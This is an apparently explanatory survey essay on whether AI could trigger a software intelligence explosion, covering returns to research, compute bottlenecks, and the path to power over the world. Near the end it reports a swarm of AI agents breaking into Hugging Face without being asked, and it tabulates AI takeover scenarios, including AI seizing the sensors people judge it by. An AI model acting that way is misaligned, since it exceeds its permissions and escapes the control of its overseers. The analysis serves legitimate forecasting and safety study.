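The final range is 0.4 to 3.6, and most of the adjustments are judgements. The doubling for more capable AI, for example, is a compromise between a factor of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. With a factor of 1.7 and everything else unchanged, the final r would be 1.02. When Davidson and Houlden count only gains that let the same chips run more copies of an AI, they get an r between 1 and 2.

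*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses more recent data on language models and lists earlier estimates. The central estimates include 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, while Eth and Davidson gave a range of 1 to 4. Only the language-model estimate has an uncertainty range entirely above 1, from 1.07 to 3.21.

His own figure for r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research staff at leading companies. He estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these are rates of 0.92 and 0.86, so r is 1.07, with a 95 percent range of 0.45 to 2.52.

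The 0.92 is a weighted average of four measurements that differ widely. The next table shows each one divided by the same growth in staff. It also includes the best guess of a writer for Epoch AI's newsletter, who thinks software progress, including work after the main training run, is much faster than most studies find.

| Measure of efficiency | Growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on science questions, after allowing for better chips | 3.2 times | 1.36 |
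| Computing power needed to train language models to a fixed standard | 2.7 times | 1.15 |
| Computing power needed to train image classifiers to a fixed standard | 2.5 times | 1.07 |
| Language-model algorithms that help equally at every scale | 1.09 times | 0.10 |
| Epoch AI newsletter's best guess for all training | 10 times | 2.7 |

The cost of running a model is the most relevant measure because it determines how many AI researchers a company can run. But the evidence for it is limited, since the estimate relies on a small set of open models between April 2024 and November 2025, whereas the staff figures mostly cover the period since late 2022.

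The growth in research input is just as uncertain. A leading company also benefits from research done elsewhere, and Tadepalli notes that research and engineering staff across the sector grow by only about 23 percent a year. With that figure, the same division gives an r of about 4.4. But if chips for experiments count as research input, input grows faster than staff numbers, and r falls to 0.8. The choice of what to count as research input can therefore move r across the threshold, even if the measurements of AI progress stay the same.

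### Why efficiency is so hard to measure

According to the Epoch AI post, no exact rate of software progress deserves much trust. Published estimates, including their error bars, range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Analysts usually pick a level of capability, find several models that reach it, and see how quickly the necessary computing power falls. They have few data points because they often don't know how much computing power a model used, and most benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth as much computing power for training. A rate calculated from these two models alone would be fivefold a month, or more than 200 million-fold a year.

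Statistical models avoid such absurd results but need stronger assumptions. The post's author admits that one of his papers assumed all companies had equally good software at any given time. A critic, Parker Whitfill, calculated that dropping this assumption could lower the growth rate by up to a factor of nine. Public data is also too limited on training after the main run, which has driven much of the recent progress. The author settles on tenfold growth a year, with an 80 percent range from twofold to fiftyfold. With Tadepalli's staff figures, that range corresponds to an r between 0.8 and 4.5.

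### Algorithms that work best at large scale

Tenfold yearly growth in software efficiency is hard to reconcile with how little AI designs seem to have changed. DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years after GPT-2, so its software should be about a million times as efficient, but the two systems don't look that different. The Epoch AI author suspects that much of the gain came from better data, including text written by other AI systems. An early example is DistilBERT, which learned from a larger model. It kept 97 percent of that model's abilities, and its own training took only 3 percent as much computing power.

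Another explanation, which would weaken the case for an explosion more, is that some algorithms save more computing power the larger the training run. Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared old and new designs by training them at several sizes. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10^15 calculations and 26 times as efficient at thirty times that scale.

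Gundlach's group accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of 2.6. Most of the total came from two changes, the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from. So researchers may have made a few discoveries that became more valuable as companies bought more chips, rather than a long series of discoveries, each a little harder than the last.

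If so, the historical figures count gains from larger training runs as gains from research effort. A software intelligence explosion could not rely on those gains, because its stock of chips is fixed. The algorithms that help at every scale improved by only about 9 percent a year, which is the basis for the r of 0.10 in the table.

That figure is probably too low for an explosion. The experiments used at most 10^18 calculations, and the researchers extrapolated the results to 10^23. They took their estimate of the contribution of better data from earlier studies and left out training after the main run. A company that already has enormous machines could also get the full benefit of a new scale-dependent algorithm at its current scale as soon as it finds one, but it would lose the further gains that come from buying more chips. To keep accelerating, its AI researchers would have to keep finding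 new algorithms of this kind. The Epoch AI author doubts this is easy, since people would otherwise have found more of them already.

He also writes that existing models of an explosion ignore the problem, which isn't quite fair to Davidson and Houlden, who cut r from 3 to 1.7 to adjust for larger machines. They base that cut on an OpenAI study that held capability fixed and found that efficiency took 16 months to double, not 9. But Gundlach's results would justify a cut of about tenfold, and any cut of more than two-thirds at this point would leave r below 1 even before returns get worse. The author now leans against an explosion, mostly because of limits on computing power, though he gives about a 15 percent chance that software efficiency will improve 100,000-fold in a year.

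### Naam's weak loop

Naam claims the present loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, with a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 where 1 would be just enough. This is much more pessimistic than most estimates of r. His chart uses a model from *The economics of recursive self-improvement*, a 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham and colleagues.

Even a loop this weak speeds up progress. In the growth equation, if human researchers keep contributing as before and AI adds a loop of strength m, progress in the long run is 1 / (1 − m) times as fast as it would be without the loop. An m of 0.1 to 0.2 makes progress 11 to 25 percent faster, and permanently doubling the pace requires an m of 0.5. METR's finding of a doubling at Anthropic doesn't by itself refute Naam, because progress can also speed up temporarily while AI takes over new tasks.

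The strength of the loop is r multiplied by the percentage by which research labour rises when AI becomes 1 percent more efficient. Once AI does all the research, that percentage is 1, so the strength of the loop equals r. While people still do part of the research, the percentage is lower, because more efficient AI doesn't speed up their work. If r is 1 and a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds 0.15 percent to research labour, the strength of the loop is 0.15, which is in the middle of Naam's range.

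His result can therefore be right about today and still be weak evidence of what happens after full automation. Naam describes the "current" loop as too weak, but he wants to know whether even fully autonomous self-improvement would run away. To extend his result to that case, he has to assume either that something keeps AI's contribution small or that r itself is between 0.1 and 0.2. Among the estimates above, only the one for algorithms that help at every scale is that low. Tadepalli points out that Cunningham's framework measures how strongly research responds overall and doesn't derive that response from the tasks AI can do. The response economists measure while AI does some of the tasks may change a great deal when AI can do nearly all of them.

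### Generation time

When r is above 1, the growth equation predicts that efficiency will grow without limit as it approaches a finite date, a vertical asymptote on a graph. In the example with β at 0.5, each doubling takes 7 percent less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into about 15 months. After fifty doublings, the next would take about a day, and after a hundred, about 40 minutes.

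Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would happen. They expect the equation to stop fitting at some point, as an equation for exponential growth does when a population runs out of food. His August 2026 paper identifies an obstacle that the equation leaves out. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI improves in rounds. A company has to design a new system, train it and put it to work before that system can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time.

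If the generation time never changes, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Growth therefore can't reach an asymptote, however large the gains. If every round squared the AI's efficiency, growth would be extremely fast, but its efficiency would still be finite on every date.

Progress reaches an asymptote only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough that all the generations together take a finite time. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described such a case in 1985. Suppose that AIs do the research and repeatedly double the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, and the whole infinite series takes four years. If the generations instead took one year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, they would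 also shrink towards zero, but their total length would grow without limit, so there would be no asymptote.

The size of each gain matters little compared with how quickly the rounds shorten. Ord proves that an asymptote needs only that the lengths of the rounds have a finite sum and that the gains add up to more than any finite amount. The gains can even shrink from round to round if they do so slowly enough, but if the rounds shorten too slowly, even enormous gains won't produce an asymptote.

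He thinks it very unlikely that the generation time can fall to zero. An AI agent can redesign the software tools around itself in seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes it good at research, so the gains soon run out. Designing a better main training run takes months. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. AI might greatly shorten each of these loops before they reach a minimum length.

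Ord finds it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases if each round of improvement takes some minimum time. Progress would start at the steady exponential rate that human researchers can sustain, then accelerate as AI shortens each round. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress would settle into a new, much faster exponential rate, then level off as the software nears its limits. This assumes that each round multiplies capability by about the same factor.

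If each round of improvement takes some minimum time, efficiency can't grow to infinity in a finite time, but it can still grow enormously within a year. For example, if each round took a month and made the software four times as efficient, a year of improvements would make it about 17 million times as efficient.

People worry most about the training part of the round. Forethought's paper tests it by assuming that whenever software progress becomes twice as fast, training has to take half as long, and the company must give up one doubling of efficiency to achieve this. If the pace would otherwise have doubled after five doublings of efficiency, it now doubles after six. This makes almost no difference to the paper's forecasts.

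Under the rule, training runs can keep getting shorter without limit, which Ord's argument makes doubtful. A three-month run would have to shrink to about 11 days if progress became eight times as fast, and to three days if it became thirty times as fast. Davidson and Houlden don't expect a thirtyfold speed-up without a new approach to AI, so a minimum training time of a few days would hardly affect their forecasts, though a minimum of a month would affect them much more.

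Ord's result also makes an explosion harder to recognise while it is happening. If AI capabilities grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, progress would be accelerating, but this pattern would not lead to an asymptote. An r above 1 over some period is evidence that progress will keep accelerating, but not proof, because returns may change later. Ord suggests that governments require leading companies to report their generation times.

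He also warns that some measures can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. For example, the average time a system works before making a mistake becomes infinite when it stops making mistakes on a particular set of tasks, even if it can't do anything else.

### How far an explosion would go

Davidson and Houlden give the most detailed estimates of an explosion's size. They imagine a company that can replace each human researcher with 30 AI researchers of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. They estimate that the extra copies would make software progress 2.8 times as fast and the faster thinking would make it 5.5 times as fast, or about 15 times as fast together. The extra copies help less because they crowd one another. Estimates based on surveys of AI researchers range from 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden choose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly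 because earlier AI systems will already have made the easier discoveries.

They also need to know how much room for improvement is left. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 calculations while learning from birth to adulthood, and guess that the first AI able to automate research will take 10^28 to train. Allowing for uncertainty, they conclude that training could become between 100 and a million times more efficient before it matches human learning.

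Human learning is itself far from perfect. A brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about a billion moments of experience in thirty years, far less data than a language model of that size would normally be trained on. Much of that experience is also irrelevant to the person's job. Davidson and Houlden think such shortcomings leave room for another four to ten orders of magnitude of improvement, for a total of six to sixteen. They call this their most uncertain assumption.

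In their simulations, r falls steadily as software approaches these limits, so every explosion eventually ends. They give the following rough probabilities that an explosion would compress several years of progress into a short time.

| Amount of progress, at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 60% | 40% |
| At least 10 years | 20% | 10% |

A year of progress here includes the usual contribution from new chips. Since the simulated company gets no new chips, it has to make six years of software progress to achieve three years of overall progress. At recent rates, that much overall progress equals training with a thousand times as much computing power.

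Much of this compression doesn't depend on acceleration. At the median speed-up of eight, a steady pace would produce eight years of software progress in a year, equivalent to four years of overall progress. With the median values, the pace rises by at most about a third, because an r of 1.2 that falls in a straight line to zero drops below 1 only a sixth of the way to the limits. So a company could make several years of progress in one even if r were slightly below 1. The chance of making ten depends much more on r starting high and staying high.

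Another version of the simulation includes the gradual increase in AI help before full automation. This raises the chance of ten years of progress in one year from 17 to 32 percent, because the simulation starts earlier, when software is further from its limits and returns are higher. Davidson and Houlden also calculate that their main model gives about a 20 percent chance of an explosion faster than the median in Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast*. They describe all of this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers.

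### More researchers or better ones

The growth equation assumes that many weak researchers can substitute for a few brilliant ones. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, which is how much AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

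In his model, progress keeps accelerating only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit progress. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the company has to spread the same chips across all of them, so the total amount of AI labour doesn't grow. Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and the lower of the two determines whether progress keeps accelerating.

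His estimate for efficiency is the 1.07 described earlier. For capability, he starts with METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that AI completes with a 50 percent success rate. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of the growth to software. He then estimates how research work divides between short and long tasks. By his figures, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. This gives an r of 3.45 for capability.

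Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. Efficiency improved fast enough in 56 percent of runs and capability in 85 percent, but both did in only 49 percent. He warns against reading this as a 49 percent chance of an explosion, because the data are too poor for a precise probability. He puts more weight on the finding that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of runs. No run in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85 percent of runs in the fastest fifth did.

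The capability estimate is less secure than it looks. The division of work between short and long tasks is based on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. METR's tasks are also tidier than real research. The capability r drops to about 1.4 if Tadepalli fits the same data from one hour upwards, and to a similar level if progress on one research task can't make up at all for a lack of progress on another. With both changes, it is only about 0.5, and people would remain the bottleneck.

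The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need. It also treats superhuman judgement about which experiments to run as just another gain in efficiency, although Kokotajlo and Lifland expect such judgement to drive much of the explosion. And it never reaches full automation, because some share of tasks always remains for people. Davidson and Houlden start from full automation, so their estimates describe what a company could do once AI does all the research, while Tadepalli's describe whether progress would be accelerating before that point.

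## Whether limited computing power would stop the acceleration

Tadepalli's model counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers. Those researchers would also need chips for experiments, because finding out whether a new way of training AI works usually requires training a system that way. If a company had a million excellent AI researchers, most of them might spend their time waiting for chips. Each extra researcher would also leave slightly less computing power for experiments, because the researchers run on chips too.

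Experiments already use most of the computing power that companies devote to research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and the rest to the final training of its products. One reason, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, is that researchers need a lot of computing power to test whether an algorithm still works at large scale.

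AI agents that do research on their own already spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), training runs and queues took up about 90 percent of a ten-week project, so an infinitely fast agent running the same experiments would have saved only about a week. In *Athanor* (2026), a four-day project with several agents, reasoning took 3.6 percent of the agents' time. The GPUs, the chips that ran the experiments, were almost never idle while an agent decided what to do next.

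### How far labour can replace chips

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another, in this case how easily research labour can replace computing power for experiments. If every idea needed a fixed amount of computing power to test, extra researchers would not help once all the chips were in use. If instead researchers could always make up for missing chips by thinking harder, a shortage would never stop them.

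The usual formula for the cases in between is a production function with constant elasticity of substitution. It takes a kind of weighted average of the two inputs, in which the scarcer one can count for more. Write Y for the pace of software progress, K for computing power and L for labour, and set all three to 1 today. Then

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where α (alpha) is the weight on computing power and ρ (rho) determines how easily the inputs replace each other. The elasticity is 1 / (1 − ρ).

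If ρ is negative, labour can only partly replace chips. If K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and Y approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ). With equal weights and a ρ of −0.5, the ceiling is (1/2)^(−2), or 4, so even an infinite number of researchers could not make progress more than four times as fast. If ρ is 0, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function that Cotra used, which has no ceiling.

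| ρ | Elasticity | Speed-up from 10 times the labour | From 100 times | From 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | None |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

A ceiling eventually ends the acceleration, because ideas keep getting harder to find after extra labour has stopped helping. But a company could make a lot of progress first. At a ρ of −0.2, a thousand times the labour would still fit ten years of software progress into one, at least until the problems got harder. New chips would raise the ceiling in proportion to their number. However, the 250-fold and 2,000-fold speed-ups in Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* would need a ρ above about −0.13 and −0.09 respectively, if better judgement counted simply as more labour.

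The ceiling also depends on the weight given to computing power. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that about two-thirds of leading companies' research spending goes on computing power. In a competitive market, that share would equal the weight. With a weight of two-thirds, the ceiling falls from 32 to 7.6 for a ρ of −0.2, and from 4 to 2.25 for a ρ of −0.5.

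A shortage of chips could prevent an explosion even without a ceiling. If ρ is 0 and computing power has a weight of two-thirds, growth in labour alone contributes only a third as much as equal growth in both inputs. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide their estimates of the returns parameter r by three, which puts all of them below 1. Davidson and Houlden made a much smaller correction, lowering r from 4 to 3 for the case where the supply of chips stops growing.

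### Two answers from the same four companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) provides the only direct estimates for AI research. It uses 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, so the companies' response should show how easily one input replaces the other.

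For example, suppose wages double relative to the price of computing power. A company would keep the same amount of computing power per employee if the elasticity were 0, and use about six times as much if it were 2.58. Whitfill and Wu's first estimate was 2.58, which would mean that labour and computing power can easily replace each other and there is no ceiling.

They then replaced computing power as an input with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning experiments close in size to a company's largest training runs. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments also grows.

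The answers differ because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Companies expanded their largest training runs faster than chips became cheaper, so testing an idea at close to full size cost more each year, even relative to wages. Meanwhile, computing power took up a growing share of spending. If the price of a calculation is what matters, companies were switching to the cheaper input, which suggests that computing power and labor are substitutes. If the price of a large experiment is what matters, they were spending a growing share on something that was becoming more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

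The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This effectively assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong." The one-to-three ratio also looks very different from the estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments, although the two figures may define research and training differently.

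The first estimate is also uncertain. It stayed above 1 in most of Whitfill and Wu's checks but fell to 0.89 when they calculated computing prices differently. With equal weights, 0.89 implies a ceiling of roughly 300. One reason to prefer the second version is that, if the first were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

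### Are the low ceilings believable?

Before that study, critics of a software intelligence explosion had to use estimates of ρ from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI used one from American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. This corresponds to a ρ of −0.4 and a ceiling of about six.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the shortage of chips the best objection to an explosion but doubts that the manufacturing figure is a good guide to AI. In such studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by only about a factor of two, while an explosion would multiply it by thousands or more. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to find that labour and capital can replace each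 other more easily, perhaps because firms have time to reorganise production around the input they have most of, and fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days.

These are good reasons not to rely on the manufacturing figure, but they don't show what the right figure is. Whitfill and Wu used data from AI companies instead and still found strong complementarity in one of their two versions. Their data also don't account for differences in the quality of labour.

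Forethought also argues that a ceiling below a tenfold speed-up is implausible, because unlimited brilliant researchers could improve every part of the process, design better experiments and stop bad ones early. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* supports this with a thought experiment comparing a normal AI company with SlowCorp, whose researchers are much slower and less able. If having such researchers would cripple a company, then moving from normal researchers to vastly faster and better ones should help enormously. The essay gives a best guess of a twentyfold speed-up and predicts at least roughly tenfold.

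The comparison assumes that better labour keeps helping about as much above the present level as it did below it. A sceptic who denies this has to explain why the limit should be so close to what human researchers happen to achieve. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected experiments to be a bottleneck even with abundant AI labour, and their estimates of how fast overall progress might become ranged from 2 to 20 times the current pace. The lower part of that range is compatible with the ceilings that Forethought rejects.

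### Smaller experiments

Forethought also replies that researchers need experiments, not computing power as such. Each time software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given kind and twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs double, so Y doubles whatever the value of ρ, and a shortage of chips would not impose a ceiling.

In their second version, Whitfill and Wu respond that better algorithms reduce the computing power that small experiments need, but also make it possible to train a more capable system in the largest run. If an experiment has to use a certain fraction of that run's computing power to be informative, the number of useful experiments stays the same. The dispute depends on how much researchers can learn about large systems from small ones. A participant in the discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*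 said that any hard limit on computing implies that, past some point, researchers learn only a tenth as much from an experiment a tenth of the size.

Forethought argues from the past decade that small experiments are enough for progress in algorithms. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near that size. If these were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and Forethought sees no sign that it did. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of Forethought's post, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, objected that each company might have kept running as many experiments as before by spending more. A company that once spent $1 million on a model and now spends $100 million can still devote half its training budget to 500 experiments, each using a thousandth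 of the budget. The post's author replied that companies' largest runs had probably grown faster than their own supplies of chips, but was not confident of this.

Companies with few chips sometimes find important algorithms. Epoch AI gives two examples from DeepSeek, and argues that scarcity pushes such companies to take risks on methods that could save a lot of computing power. But the gains that Gundlach's group measured from the Transformer grew with the size of the training run, so small experiments would have understated them. Researchers can still predict such gains if they grow regularly from one size to the next, but not if an idea seems useless in every small test.

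### Better use of the chips

AI researchers could also get more from the chips they have. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents used only 52 percent of their GPU time for work needed for the answer. Another 22 percent went to unnecessary work, and the GPUs were idle for the rest. Telling the agents to finish faster or keep every GPU busy did not solve the problem, but combining instructions with ordinary software removed over 80 percent of the extra time. This gain is substantial, but a company can make it only once, and eliminating all the waste would less than double the useful work.

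Choosing better experiments has no such obvious limit. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten AI agents each had up to 1,000 GPU-hours to train a model. Agents that used more did not produce models that people rated more highly (the correlation was −0.21). One agent used only 19 GPU-hours, and people preferred its model to two whose agents had used about 1,000 each. This suggests that an agent's skill can matter more than how much computing power it uses. But the agents differed in ability and chose how much to use, so the results don't show that computing power is unimportant.

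Forethought gives most weight to the broader argument that a company can improve AI in several ways and needs only one that a shortage of chips doesn't block. It might learn from small experiments, design much better experiments, or improve the software tools around an AI system. But one way is enough only if it can improve AI a lot, and Ord expects the gains from better tools to run out quickly.

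Given all its replies, Forethought thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. Although it argues strongly against the low ceilings, it gives only a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new chips.

### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets to measure how much computing power affects their progress. They also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. The second test would directly address the dispute over small experiments, but only a few companies have enough chips to run it at the largest scale.

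Cunningham and colleagues propose randomising both labour and computing power across teams in a company. This is expensive, so they suggest using AI labour in place of human labour. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

The managers' answers would probably be too imprecise to help. With equal weights, doubling only the researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 1.41 if ρ is 0 and 1.40 if ρ is −0.2. Nobody could reliably tell these apart, even though the speed-up from adding researchers has no limit if ρ is 0 and can't exceed 32 if ρ is −0.2. With a hundred times as many researchers, the speed-ups are 10 and 6. This is a strong reason to run the experiment with AI agents, because a company can multiply their number by a hundred for a test but can't do the same with people.

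No published study has randomly varied the amounts of labour and computing power inside a leading AI company, but smaller studies have begun to hold computing power fixed. *AutoScientists* (2026) gives teams of agents the same computing power for experiments as a single agent, but lets them use more for discussion and planning. It finds that nine agents is not the best team size for every task. *TasteVal* (2026) compares how well AI systems and human experts choose experiments, giving each researcher 40 GPU-hours and a separate coding agent. A large gap in results on the same budget would show how far judgement can substitute for computing power. Both studies work at a tiny scale, so neither can show whether the findings would hold for the largest training runs.

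### What a doubling of progress would rule out

METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled offers a rough check on the ceilings, which apply to software progress. If AI caused the whole doubling, Cotra's method gives software progress that is 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If AI caused only 80 percent of the acceleration, as METR guesses, software progress is about 2.2 to 2.6 times as fast.

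With equal weights, a ρ of −1 gives a ceiling of 2, which either range rules out. Neither range rules out the ceilings of 4 for a ρ of −0.5, about six for manufacturing, or 32 for a ρ of −0.2. If computing power has a weight of two-thirds, the ceiling for a ρ of −0.5 is 2.25, so a software speed-up of 2.5 to 3 would rule out that value of ρ too. At the bottom of METR's plausible range, software progress is at most about 1.6 times as fast, which would not rule out any of the equal-weight ceilings.

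A reliable measure of the labour uplift would further narrow the possible values of ρ. To speed up software progress 2.5 to 3 times, researchers would need to work about 6 to 9 times as fast if ρ is 0, 8 to 12 times if it is −0.2, and 14 to 42 times if it is −0.5. The twelvefold speed-up reported in Anthropic's informal staff polls would fit −0.2 better than −0.5, but staff have overestimated such gains before. Extra chips for experiments could also account for part of the speed-up.

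Further acceleration would be more informative. If AI made overall progress three times as fast, software progress would have to be 4 to 5 times as fast, which would rule out a ρ of −0.5 with equal weights. The manufacturing estimate would not be ruled out until software progress was nearly six times as fast.

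## From superhuman AI to power in the world

A company could have AI systems that are the best researchers in the world without gaining any more control over armies, factories or governments. The fourth of the five steps is that this research ability gives such control to the company, a state or the AI itself. The fifth is that nobody stops the process before then.

### A decisive advantage

Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources that would let its holder dominate the world. New weapons are the most obvious way to get one. MacAskill and Moorhouse list candidates including biological weapons, drone swarms and technologies nobody has thought of yet.

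A lead of a few months may not be enough to dominate the world, even if an intelligence explosion made it worth six years of human research. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945 and did not come to rule the world, partly because it had few bombs and partly because it didn't try. A lead may also be harder to keep if AI speeds up rivals and their spies too, since staying three months ahead could then be as hard as staying six years ahead is now.

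A country could also win by running more AI workers than its rival. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. With equally good AI, it could run nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces. If China used half its computing power for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for everything else (8.5 units to 0.5, where one unit is China's total).

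An AI acting on its own would start without factories or soldiers, but it could attack computers. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei (2026) worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet's hardware and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Even a disaster on that scale would leave the AI far short of controlling the world.

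Nobody knows how large an advantage would be decisive. An AI that had to outproduce its opponents would first need a large share of the world's economy, but one that was very good at persuasion and at turning its opponents against one another might need much less. For example, a few hundred Spaniards brought down the Aztec empire, but only with the help of many thousands of local allies.

### The industrial explosion

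Lasting power over the physical world requires factories, power stations and machines. In an industrial explosion, AI and robots build factories that make more robots, so physical output grows faster and faster. *The industrial explosion*, an essay on how this might happen, divides it into three stages.

In the first stage, people still do the manual work, but AI directs them. Individual workers become about twice as productive, better-run organisations triple output, and twice as many people do manual work. Together these changes multiply output by 12, which the essay rounds to 10 and estimates will take a few years. In the second stage, robots replace the human workers, and the stock of robots and factories can double about once a year with today's physical technology. The third stage depends on nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things on a very small scale.

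All this would start later and go more slowly than an explosion in software. By the essay's estimates, AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robot technology takes perhaps one to four years to double. Robots also take longer to build more robots than AI takes to help improve AI.

Current production is far from the second stage. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot output doubles about every three years on average, and that it can't grow much faster until new factories open. The supply of precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, exact movement, limits production of humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times what manufacturers make now. Epoch AI expects that limit to rise. If output started at 500,000 and doubled every year, manufacturers would need eleven years to make a billion robots.

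Damon Binder also finds that an economy with free labour could double in about a year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* explains that he uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others, to work out how fast such an economy could reproduce itself. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder objected that the analysis shows such growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, because the tables don't show whether AI will supply free labour or whether governments will permit the necessary construction.

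If it did happen, it could greatly change the balance of power. If a country that produces a fifth of the world's output doubled its output every year while everyone else's grew by 3 percent, it would outproduce the rest of the world combined in just over two years. That country doesn't have to be the one that built the best AI. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could achieve industrial dominance even if they lost the race to build advanced AI.

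Testing and training add to the delays from construction. A company has to test a new drug on people and wait for the results, and an army has to learn to use a new weapon. Slow adoption, which sceptics expect to hold back AI's effects for decades, adds more time. But these delays restrain careful users more than reckless ones. Someone making a biological weapon doesn't need a regulator's approval, and an AI that already runs a country's power grid avoids the delay of building one.

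### What takeover scenarios assume

In an AI takeover, AI systems with goals people would not endorse come to make the most important decisions about the future. The best-known scenarios differ in how fast AI improves, how many systems are involved, and whether developers can keep AI behaving as intended by correcting each fault as it appears, which is a rough measure of how hard alignment is.

| Scenario | Takeoff | AI systems | Does correcting faults work? | How AI gains control |
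|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Brain in a box" | Fast | One | There is no time to try | It overpowers the world from a weak starting position |
| "Flash economy" | Fast, over months | Several | Perhaps, but there is no time | They divide up industry and defend it against people |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | Gradual | Many | Partly | People hand over more and more decisions |
| "Another (outer) alignment failure story" | Gradual | Many | For a while | AI trained to make things look good seizes the sensors and cameras that people judge it by |
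| "Production web" | Gradual | Many | For a while, but few people try | AI-run companies maximise output and use up what people need to live |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | Gradual | Many | Hardly at all | AI that wants influence turns on people during a crisis |
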